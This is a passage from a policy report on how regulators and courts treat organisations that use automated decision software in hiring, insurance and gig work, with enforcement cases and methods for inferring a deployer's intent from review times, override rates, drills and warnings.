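The three insurers described at the start of this report would largely fall outside the Texas and Colorado laws. Texas exempts insurers and the developers of their software from its discrimination ban if the insurers are subject to insurance laws on unfair practices. Even without that exemption, ending a patient's care too early is not discrimination unless the insurer singles out a protected group. Colorado exempts health insurers' coverage decisions from most of its new law, though insurers must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology. The AI Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and decisions about public benefits, so a private insurer's tool for ending care may not be covered. Of these laws, only the GDPR clearly applies to all three insurers, if they operate in Europe.

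Suppose three employers use the same software, which marks down applicants over 50, and at each one a recruiter signs every rejection without reading the application. The mistaken employer thinks that the software measures skill and that the recruiters check its work. The indifferent employer has ignored a year of complaints from older applicants. The calculating employer bought the software to get a younger workforce.

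| Employer | Texas | GDPR | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | No violation | Probable breach; a fine only if it could not have been unaware that nobody was checking | Must give notices and reviews; 60 days to fix most lapses |
| Indifferent | Probably no violation | Probable breach; a fine for negligence is likely | Same duties; 60 days unless it knew of the lapse or repeated it |
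| Calculating | Violation if the attorney general proves its purpose; 60 days to cure | Probable breach; a larger fine if the regulator proves intent | Same duties; no violation if it gives the notices and genuine reviews |

The GDPR is the only one of the three that is likely to penalise the indifferent employer for what it failed to do. The employer would breach Article 22 because no person really made the decision, so the regulator would not have to prove that the employer wanted to exclude older people, or even that the software excluded them. If the employer's worldwide turnover were €1 billion, the maximum fine would be €40 million. But the regulator would have to establish that the recruiters signed off decisions they had not really made, and an employer facing a fine of that size would probably contest this.

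Colorado's law would do little about the calculating employer's purpose, but it could catch the sham review. If a rejected applicant asked for reconsideration and a recruiter again signed without reading, that would break the law. If the attorney general could show that the employer had planned this, the employer would lose its right to 60 days' notice. If each sham review counted as a violation, the penalty for 500 of them could reach $10 million. The employer could avoid the penalty by giving honest reviews to the few applicants who asked, while its software kept rejecting the rest.

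## Enforcement cases against organisations using AI to decide

A real case closely resembles that of the calculating employer, which bought software to get a younger workforce. iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, asked applicants for their date of birth. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, the companies set their application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Few cases against deployers have such direct evidence of intent, and in several the regulator did not need evidence of intent.

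### iTutorGroup: an age limit in the software

The EEOC said the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them discovered the rule after an immediate rejection. She reapplied with the same details except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

US law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. An employer whose software had learned from past hiring data to mark down older people could plausibly claim not to have known. But someone must have deliberately set the limits of 55 for women and 60 for men, so the companies meant to reject people because of their age. Their motive is less clear. The limits match the ages at which women in office jobs and men could then retire in China, so a manager may have copied a familiar convention. Even so, the companies would have intended to turn older applicants away.

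Ignorance of American law could have affected how much the companies owed, because the statute doubles back pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. The companies settled, so no court decided this point.

The EEOC must try to reach an agreement with an employer before it can sue, so the case began near the base of the pyramid. The attempt failed, and the EEOC sued in May 2022. In August 2023 the companies agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, or less than $1,825 each, which is a small sum for deliberate discrimination. They also agreed to train their staff, invite the applicants to apply again and accept several years of monitoring, but denied any wrongdoing.

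### Rite Aid: a ban without proof of intent

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. The software compared faces on camera with a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When it found a match, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

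The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair business practices, filed a complaint in December 2023 alleging that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

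According to the FTC, Rite Aid had reason to doubt the software from the start. One supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, yet Rite Aid did not test the system before using it. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed media attention and customers' reactions as the only risk. Later, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single image in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid kept using the system without properly tracking false matches. If this is true, Rite Aid resembles the indifferent insurer, and its conduct was probably reckless.

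Rite Aid disputed the allegations when it settled. It described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and pointed out that it had stopped more than three years earlier. Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation. No court decided what Rite Aid had known, and the FTC would not have had to prove it, because the US legal test for unfair practices does not consider state of mind. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

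Rite Aid had also settled an earlier FTC case, in 2010, about pharmacies that had thrown labelled pill bottles and job applications into open bins. It agreed then to run a comprehensive programme for protecting personal information, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that it had broken that order as well. Under a test like OSHA's, which requires a substantially similar hazard, the facial recognition might not have counted as a repeat violation, because the earlier case was about how Rite Aid threw away records.

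The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them. This is a narrow form of incapacitation, since Rite Aid could still sell medicines. Such a ban suits a regulator that is unsure of a deployer's intent, because it prevents the harm whether the deployer acted carelessly or deliberately.

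The FTC did not fine Rite Aid, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Breaching an order can lead to a penalty, but Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings. The ban also came too late to stop the harm and could only keep Rite Aid from starting again. Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy a second time in 2025 and closed its last stores that October, so there was almost nothing left for the ban to restrict.

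### Uber: a record fine and an open question about intent

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026, the second-largest so far under the GDPR. PPC Land (2026) describes software that tracked drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. The software suspended drivers' accounts, which stopped them earning through Uber, when it flagged possible fraud, such as an apparent detour to raise the fare. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, the authority found, to permanent removal if they persisted.

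In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". If that is right, Uber's system went beyond decision support, because no person made the decision, even formally.

In 2020 a human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber also failed to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions but has since stopped both violations.

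The CJEU held in Deutsche Wohnen that a GDPR fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. The official summaries of the Uber decision do not specify whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and the Dutch authority had not published the full text by early September, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026).

The authority's previous decision against Uber may show how it reasoned. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit boete Uber doorgifte naar VS* (2024) fined the company €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without the required safeguards. Uber cited Deutsche Wohnen and argued that the authority could not fine it unless it had acted intentionally or negligently. The authority replied that Uber could have known from the GDPR and earlier rulings what the transfers required. It called the breach culpable,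 a term that covers both intent and negligence, without deciding which applied.

Uber argued in writing that processing the data centrally in the United States was crucial to its service and to protecting drivers. At a hearing, it explained that this made the service faster and more efficient. The authority suspected that efficiency was the real reason, but there is no sign that motive affected the fine.

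Under guidelines that European regulators share, intent or negligence counts once, as part of the seriousness of the breach. If the seriousness is high, the calculation starts at between 20% and 100% of the maximum fine. In 2024 the authority chose a figure near the bottom of that range, partly because Uber had already ended the breach. In 2026 it went much higher:

| | 2024 fine | 2026 fine |
|---|---|---|
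| Breach | Data transfers to the United States | Automatic deactivations and poor information |
| Period | August 2021 to November 2023 | 2018 to 2022 |
| Uber's annual turnover | €34.2 billion | €44.5 billion |
| Maximum fine (4%) | €1.37 billion | €1.78 billion |
| Actual fine | €290 million | €825 million |
| Share of the maximum | 21% | 46% |

If the authority had taken 21% of the maximum again, the fine would have been about €377 million. Uber's growth therefore accounts for only a small part of the increase. A finding of intent may explain some of the rest, but so may the longer period, the drivers' loss of income, the second violation or Uber's record. The full decision is needed to tell how much intent added to the fine, if anything.

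Court cases brought by other drivers give some idea of what Uber knew. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports an order from April 2021, during the period covered by the fine. It was apparently a default judgment, given when a defendant does not respond, so the court did not test Uber's defence. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in another case Uber said a risk team in Krakow investigated every suspected fraud by hand. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyer.

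Uber could argue that it honestly believed its reviews were adequate, because a court had agreed that they were. But Uber was in a far better position than any court to know what the Krakow team actually did.

Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. However, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which seems to imply that it once did. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure omits the fraud suspensions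 and covers only one of the years at issue, but the authority has not published a total.

The fine was Uber's fourth from the Dutch authority, after fines of €600,000 in 2018, €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 fines grew out of the same French complaint but penalised other violations, and the authority imposed them after the automatic deactivations had stopped. The rising sums therefore do not show the authority climbing the pyramid in response to continued deactivations. Published accounts of the case mention no earlier warning or order from the authority about deactivations. In March 2025, years after the conduct ended, the authority opened a consultation on what counts as meaningful human intervention.

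A private case gives better evidence of how Uber responded to pressure. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay dismissed drivers €584,000 for failing to comply with a transparency order, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. This suggests that Uber was unresponsive to the court, although a dispute over how much it had to disclose could also explain the delay.

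Uber has appealed against the 2026 fine, and Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, expects the appeals to take several years. Uber is still contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines. The outcome could differ greatly from the announced fine, since the Deutsche Wohnen fine eventually fell by 94%. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a class action. A separate Dutch claim, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber still sets drivers' pay and allocates rides through unlawful automated decisions.

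### Cigna and UnitedHealth: allegations that courts have yet to test

Patients rather than regulators have brought the cases against health insurers, and the main rulings so far have decided only which claims can proceed. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, a few months after ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal in the PxDx system. The patients alleged that Cigna had used PxDx to avoid the individual reviews it owed them.

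If that average is accurate, the managers who designed the process probably knew that the doctors were not reading the files. But it does not show that the refusals were wrong, or that Cigna wanted wrong ones. An internal estimate from 2014, also reported by ProPublica, is better evidence of what Cigna expected. Staff were considering adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. They expected Cigna to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. They also expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so Cigna knew that hardly anyone would check its refusals. That does not prove bad faith, because some of the tests may have been unnecessary.

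In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. At this stage the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. He found it plausible that Cigna had departed from its own plan terms, which required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary. The plaintiffs could win on that point without proving that Cigna meant to refuse valid claims.

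The lawsuit over nH Predict involves a stronger accusation. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company knew the tool was unreliable but kept using it because so few patients appeal, and that it pressed staff to keep stays close to the tool's projections. If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth resembles the calculating insurer, or at least a knowing one. The families put the tool's error rate at 90%, but they based this figure on appeals alone. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need.

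In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth had told members that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions, without mentioning AI. To prove breach of contract, the families need only show that the company did not do what it had promised. The reason for the staff targets could matter to the good faith claim, because courts often distinguish bad faith from an honest mistake.

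The case was still going in 2026, when Potter wrote about it. Whatever its outcome, it gives the families' lawyers a way to obtain internal documents about the tool and the targets, which the regulator did not have when it issued its 2024 guidance to insurers. But unlike a regulator, the families could not start with a warning, and they would have to persuade the judge to order the insurer to stop while the case continues.

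### New York City: a duty that few employers visibly met

An employer can break New York City's law on hiring software regardless of its intent. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year comparing results by sex and ethnic group, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day can count as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer more than $500,000.

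Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so those without audits were not necessarily breaking it. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

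The department has powers that the students lacked, but it used them very little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit showing that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Employers that never tell applicants about their software may generate the fewest complaints. People who did want to complain could also struggle to reach the department, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about hiring tools failed to get through to it.

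The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors did not establish whether those employers had misunderstood the law or chosen to ignore it. The department could have learned something about this by writing to each employer and seeing which ones responded, but it had not identified most of them as potential cases.

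## Inferring a deployer's intent from its records and behaviour

A regulator with the power to demand records can learn much about why a deployer broke a rule. It can examine how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the software, what targets they have, how they are paid, and how the deployer set its threshold. It can also check how the deployer handles appeals, how it reacted to warnings from the provider, whether it commissioned audits, what its staff wrote to each other, and whether it reported its own failures. Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation, so the regulator also needs to know what evidence would rule that explanation out.

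Innocent explanations are probably common. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published findings from its contact with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. Most of the employers thought they were using decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that managers often weighed up the high scorers but were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the low scorers. In one case study, the manager was trained to review every candidate but only glanced at those marked "red" before rejecting them. The same process can therefore give successful candidates real human review and rejected candidates none. Most of the employers were probably sincere,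 although one that knew it was not using decision support would have given the ICO the same answer.

### Review time

Very short reviews suggest that nobody reads the file. An average of 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, is hard to explain any other way, but most cases are less clear, because the decision may be simple or a nurse may already have prepared it. Reviewers also speed up when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments that varied the share of images containing a target, for example from 50% down to 2%. When targets were rare, people missed more of them and cleared the other images faster. Reviewers whose software is nearly always right may gradually start approving its decisions quickly in the same way, without any pressure from their employer.

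The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) says that no single review time is ideal, because decisions differ. Comparing review times within one deployer is more useful than setting a fixed minimum. Reviews should take longer when the file is longer or the case is contested. The system's log can also show whether the reviewer opened the file.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software testing, recommends allowing more time for a decision than a competent reviewer needs. A deployer's staffing plan may show whether its managers knew they were allowing too little time. Ten reviewers who work seven hours a day and need four minutes per case can handle 1,050 cases a day. If managers send them 3,000 a day, about two-thirds cannot get a proper review. A manager might not have done this calculation at the start, but would find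 it hard to plead ignorance after the reviewers had cleared all 3,000 every day for a year.

### Override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. Regulators can calculate it easily, but it proves little. Suppose that 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that reviewers override ten, all correctly. The override rate is 1%. The reviewers have caught 20% of the errors and let 40 through, but a regulator can see this only if it knows that 50 recommendations were wrong. Other deployers could have very different reviews behind similar or higher rates:

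| Per 1,000 recommendations | Deployer A | Deployer B | Deployer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Overrides | 10, all correct | 10, all correct | 50, all mistaken |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 0 | 100 |

A and B have the same override rate, although B's reviewers miss nothing. C has the highest rate but the worst decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases closely.

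The same problem affects a statistic from Spain, where police use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a reason to question whether officers exercise their own judgement. The question is fair, but if the system were right 95% of the time, officers who judged every case correctly would agree with it just as often. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that when a person's own judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell from the decision whether the person relied on it.

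Honest reviewers also miss errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

Reviewers may also be afraid to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Clerks could correct the result, but their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely made corrections, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority attributes to fear of punishment. The ministry may only have wanted consistent decisions, but the warnings made the clerks' power to correct results a largely nominal safeguard.

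*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This holds only if the person has seen enough cases. A reviewer who sees 100 cases has a 90% chance of encountering no errors if the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, but less than a 1% chance if it is wrong in 5% of cases.

A deployer can tell agreement from deference by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. For example, two reviewers might each handle 200 cases and override the software in two, giving both an override rate of 1%. The first disagreed with the software only in those two cases, while the second disagreed in 20 and gave way in 18. Only the second is deferring, and he may be right to do so if the software is more accurate than he is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds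 two checks that take less work, which are to require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and to audit a sample of the agreements.

### Reliance drills

A more direct method is to feed reviewers errors that the tester knows about. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. The tester deliberately worsens the AI's advice and watches whether the user still follows it on a problem the user would have solved better alone. Companies do something similar when they send staff fake scam emails. Many airports also project images of bombs, guns or knives onto X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures their performance (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

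In the procedure Hunter and colleagues describe, a tester at an insurer would first choose an error that a competent reviewer should notice, such as a projection of 16 days for a patient whose file plainly supports 30. The tester then assesses the risk. A drill in the middle of normal work is most realistic, but it can do harm if nobody stops the wrong decision in time, so the insurer would need to hold back the refusal letter or use an invented patient. After the drill, the tester corrects any harm and tells the reviewers what happened. The responses Hunter and colleagues recommend escalate like a small enforcement pyramid inside the firm, from a simple warning for a reviewer who fails, to training, to removing the AI from the workplace in the extreme case.

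If reviewers catch ten of 50 errors planted in a drill, the best estimate of their catch rate is 20%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. If they catch two of ten, the range is 3% to 56%, which is too wide to support any sanction. A drill can also overstate the catch rate. If the tester makes errors common, reviewers will be more alert than usual, as in the X-ray experiments. The deployer may also choose obvious errors. The regulator or an independent tester should therefore choose them, especially given Gujarat's experience with auditors whom industrial plants picked and paid.

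A low catch rate alone does not reveal a deployer's intent, but a second test can show the cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends comparing how many errors reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch given enough time and resources. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 errors without time pressure and 10 of 50 at their usual pace. They know how to do the work, but their workload, which the deployer controls, prevents it. If they catch only 10 in both conditions, they probably lack training or information. In either case, the deployer now knows that its review does not work, and its response is much better evidence of its intent than the catch rate.

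Hunter and colleagues propose drills but have not tested whether they are worth the cost. They warn that staff may become anxious, over-correct and reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.

### Targets, thresholds and providers' warnings

A regulator can learn more about a deployer's intent from managers' decisions, such as the targets they set, than from the conduct of reviewers, who may have had little choice. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched welfare recipients' reported incomes against tax data and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Such targets suggest that management values speed over accuracy. They may also have an innocent explanation, since most large offices set targets and the managers may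 not have known how long a check takes. Evidence that staff had complained, or that managers had timed the work, would weaken that explanation.

Outcome targets are harder to excuse. The Dutch paper describes a hypothetical firm that handles claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. But a manager might legitimately use an expected range of refusals to spot unusual reviewers. The regulator can check whether the firm questions reviewers who fall above the range as well as those below it, and whether bonuses and dismissals depend on refusals or on errors.

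The absence of a written target does not clear a deployer. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness whether those interests were explicit or only implied.

A threshold that causes many valid claims to be refused suggests that the deployer accepted those refusals to save money. But the deployer may have kept the provider's default setting, or chosen the threshold to match the number of reviewers it had. It may also have chosen discriminatory criteria without meaning to discriminate. Part-time work, for example, can stand in for sex. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that developers may not know that a feature stands in for a protected trait, especially when the link appears only in a combination of features. The best evidence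 of intent is what the deployer saw before it chose. If managers compared two settings, saw that one produced three times as many wrongful refusals, and chose it for the savings, they knowingly accepted the extra refusals.

Ignoring a provider's warning suggests recklessness, but providers may put general disclaimers in every contract, and a notice may reach the purchasing department without reaching anyone who runs the reviews. A specific warning, such as a notice that the tool underestimates the needs of patients over 85, is stronger evidence because the deployer can act on it. The regulator should therefore ask who received it, when, and whether anyone checked those patients' cases.

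### Appeals, audits, messages and self-reports

An insurer that loses most appeals and changes nothing looks indifferent. However, patients often send new documents with an appeal, so a reversal need not mean that the first decision was careless. To tell the difference, the regulator can count the reversals that relied only on information already in the file and check whether the same mistake recurs. A deployer that wants to learn from appeals will correct similar cases, while a calculating one may concede every appeal because so few people appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may decide against appealing because they do not know how or fear the consequences, so a small number of appeals is not a sign of good decisions.

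Whether a deployer commissioned an audit is some evidence of whether it wants to know about its errors, but a small firm may be unable to afford an audit and a large one may buy a favourable report. Regulators can learn more about intent from what the auditor could see and how the deployer responded to bad findings.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) does not show that firms that monitor themselves behave better in other ways. Mumtaz and colleagues examined news and other reports of 480 AI incidents. Organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them, and 87.5% of these showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that the group is small and that incidents which firms find and fix quietly seldom become public. Their coding also counted the way an incident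 came to light as evidence of monitoring, so incidents that firms found themselves were almost bound to score well.

Internal messages can be the most direct evidence of intent, such as a manager's remark that a tool is useful because it ends care early. But the remark may be a joke, or the opinion of someone with no influence over the purchase, so the regulator should find out whether the writer had power over the decision, whether the message came before it, and whether the firm then acted accordingly. A lack of incriminating messages means little, since firms can train staff to be careful about what they write, as Intel did.

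Documents that a deployer writes for an inspection are even weaker evidence of its intent. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) observe in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that, with hindsight, a firm could justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible option.

Voluntary reports of a failure suggest good faith, although the EPA's experience shows that firms also report failures because they expect to be caught. A report that reaches the regulator before any complaint, gives the number of people affected and offers to reconsider their cases is more convincing than one that follows a journalist's call, because it puts a burden on the deployer.

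### Combining two signals

A regulator can combine several signals using Bayes' rule, since no single signal is conclusive. For each kind of deployer, it multiplies that kind's share of all deployers by the probability that such a deployer would show the signal, then divides by the sum of these products across all kinds. The following numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

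Suppose 2,000 deployers are breaking a rule on human review. Of these, 75% are willing but ill-equipped (like the mistaken insurer described earlier), 20% are indifferent, and 5% are evaders, who planned the violation. The regulator first looks for very short reviews, then sends each deployer that has them a specific warning and checks whether anything changes.

| | Willing but ill-equipped | Indifferent | Evaders |
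|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers at the start | 1,500 (75%) | 400 (20%) | 100 (5%) |
| Probability of very short reviews | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Deployers with very short reviews | 450 (55%) | 280 (34%) | 90 (11%) |
| Probability of no change after the warning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Deployers with both signals | 45 (18%) | 140 (54%) | 72 (28%) |

Most deployers with very short reviews are willing to comply. Evaders are three times as likely as willing deployers to have such reviews, but there were 15 times as many willing deployers to begin with. The response to a warning is more informative, because evaders are eight times as likely as willing deployers to ignore it. Even so, only 28% of the deployers that ignored the warning are evaders, and the most common type is indifferent. Among the 563 deployers that changed after the warning, 72% are willing, 25% indifferent and 3% evaders.

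The result depends on the starting shares. With the same probabilities for the signals, the deployers that show both would divide as follows:

| Starting shares (willing, indifferent, evaders) | After both signals |
|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 41%, 48%, 11% |
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 18%, 54%, 28% |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 6%, 50%, 44% |

The share of evaders ranges from 11% to 44% across the three cases, so a regulator that guesses the starting shares badly could be far off about how many of the group are evaders. Indifferent deployers make up about half of the group in all three cases, which suggests that a regulator should plan its next step mainly with them in mind.

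The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent within each kind of deployer, which is often untrue. Reviewers who spend a few seconds on each case will hardly ever override the software, so once the regulator knows that reviews are short, a low override rate adds almost no information. If the regulator treated it as a separate signal with the same probabilities, it would raise the estimated share of evaders from 11% to 20% with almost no new evidence.

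Lack of staff creates a similar link among willing deployers, because it both shortens reviews and slows a firm's response to a warning. If 30% of the willing deployers with short reviews failed to change after the warning, instead of 10%, the deployers showing both signals would be 39% willing, 40% indifferent and 21% evaders. An overstretched firm would look like a defiant one more often than the first calculation implied.

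### The warning as a test of intent

A deployer may not know it is in breach until it is warned. A specific warning rules out ignorance as an explanation, because it tells the deployer what is wrong and what should change. A deployer that then carries on is at least reckless and probably acting knowingly, whatever its earlier state of mind. The warning therefore tests intent and creates a clear record of what the deployer knew, as an earlier citation does for OSHA.

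The test works only if the warning is specific. A letter that tells insurers to "ensure meaningful review" leaves a willing firm unsure what to do. Suppose that 40% of willing firms, 60% of indifferent firms and 80% of evaders make no visible change after such a letter. Among the 2,000 deployers, those that had short reviews and made no visible change would be 43% willing, 40% indifferent and 17% evaders. Knowing how firms responded to the letter would therefore add only a little to what the short reviews already showed about intent.

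Warnings can also preserve a regulator's authority. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, model a regulator with a limited budget that drops a case if the violation stops after a warning. Suppose it can afford ten prosecutions a year, the fine is 500,000 and compliance costs 100,000. If ten firms break the rule, each expects to pay 500,000, so complying is cheaper. If 100 firms break it, each expects to pay only 50,000 on average, so violating is cheaper. Widespread compliance and widespread violation can therefore both persist. A wave of honest mistakes could push an industry from compliance into violation. Warnings make this much less likely because firms that broke the rule by mistake can return to compliance without using up the prosecution budget. Such a wave could plausibly follow a new law that many deployers misunderstand at once.

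There is little evidence that warnings work in practice. Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* reproduces the legal scholar Delcianna Winders's conclusion that hardly any published data exist on their effectiveness. A little evidence comes from Connecticut, where the Connecticut Attorney General (2024) sent more than a dozen notices in the first six months of the state's privacy law, giving firms a chance to fix violations, and reported that many companies took prompt steps. These initial responses do not show whether the companies were still complying a year later.

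Innocent deployers may fail the test because they lack capacity. Langer and colleagues note that uncertainty about the rules affects small businesses most, because they cannot afford a compliance department. A regulator can reduce these false alarms by first asking for steps any firm can take, such as replying within two weeks, naming the person responsible and explaining what is preventing compliance. An overstretched benefit agency can send that reply even if it needs six months to hire reviewers, and it can suspend the software for the riskiest decisions in the meantime. A deployer that neither replies nor asks for more time gives much stronger evidence of indifference than one that misses a deadline.

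### Deployers that learn to look responsive

An evader that understands the test will adapt to it, for example by telling reviewers to keep each file open for two minutes, override a few harmless recommendations every day, and choose reasons from a ready-made list. Volkswagen's recall similarly responded to the regulators' complaint while making the deception more effective.

Suppose evaders learn to make a visible change after the warning, so that only 20% of them make none, instead of 80%. Of the deployers that make no visible change, 22% are then willing, 69% indifferent and 9% evaders. Among those that respond, the share of evaders rises from 3% to 12%, about what it was before the warning. The test still identifies many indifferent deployers but no longer helps to find evaders, who would benefit if the regulator relaxed after every prompt response.

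Regulators should prefer signals that a deployer can produce only by doing the job properly. Review times and override rates are easy to manufacture. Catching errors that an outsider plants without notice is much harder, and a firm whose reviewers do so consistently is protecting people whatever its motives. Reopening old refusals and repaying the people affected is also convincing, because it costs money. The regulator should repeat its checks some months after the response, on dates that the deployer cannot predict, because deployers may behave better when they expect a check. US counties, for example, had cleaner air on days when they expected a pollution reading.

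### Records a deployer would have to keep

A regulator can use most of these methods only if the deployer has kept records. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) lists the fields a log should contain under the EU AI Act: the system, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It also checks for a link to the system version in use, which lets an investigator reproduce the result.

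These fields are enough to reconstruct what the software did, but inferring intent requires more information about the people involved. A useful log would also contain the reviewer's judgement before seeing the recommendation, when the reviewer opened and closed the file, the final decision with a reason, and the result of any appeal. It should record each change of threshold with its date, author and reason, because a reason recorded on the day is far better evidence than one that lawyers supply two years later. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for AI developers that includes a field for justifying a threshold, and deployers could adopt that field.

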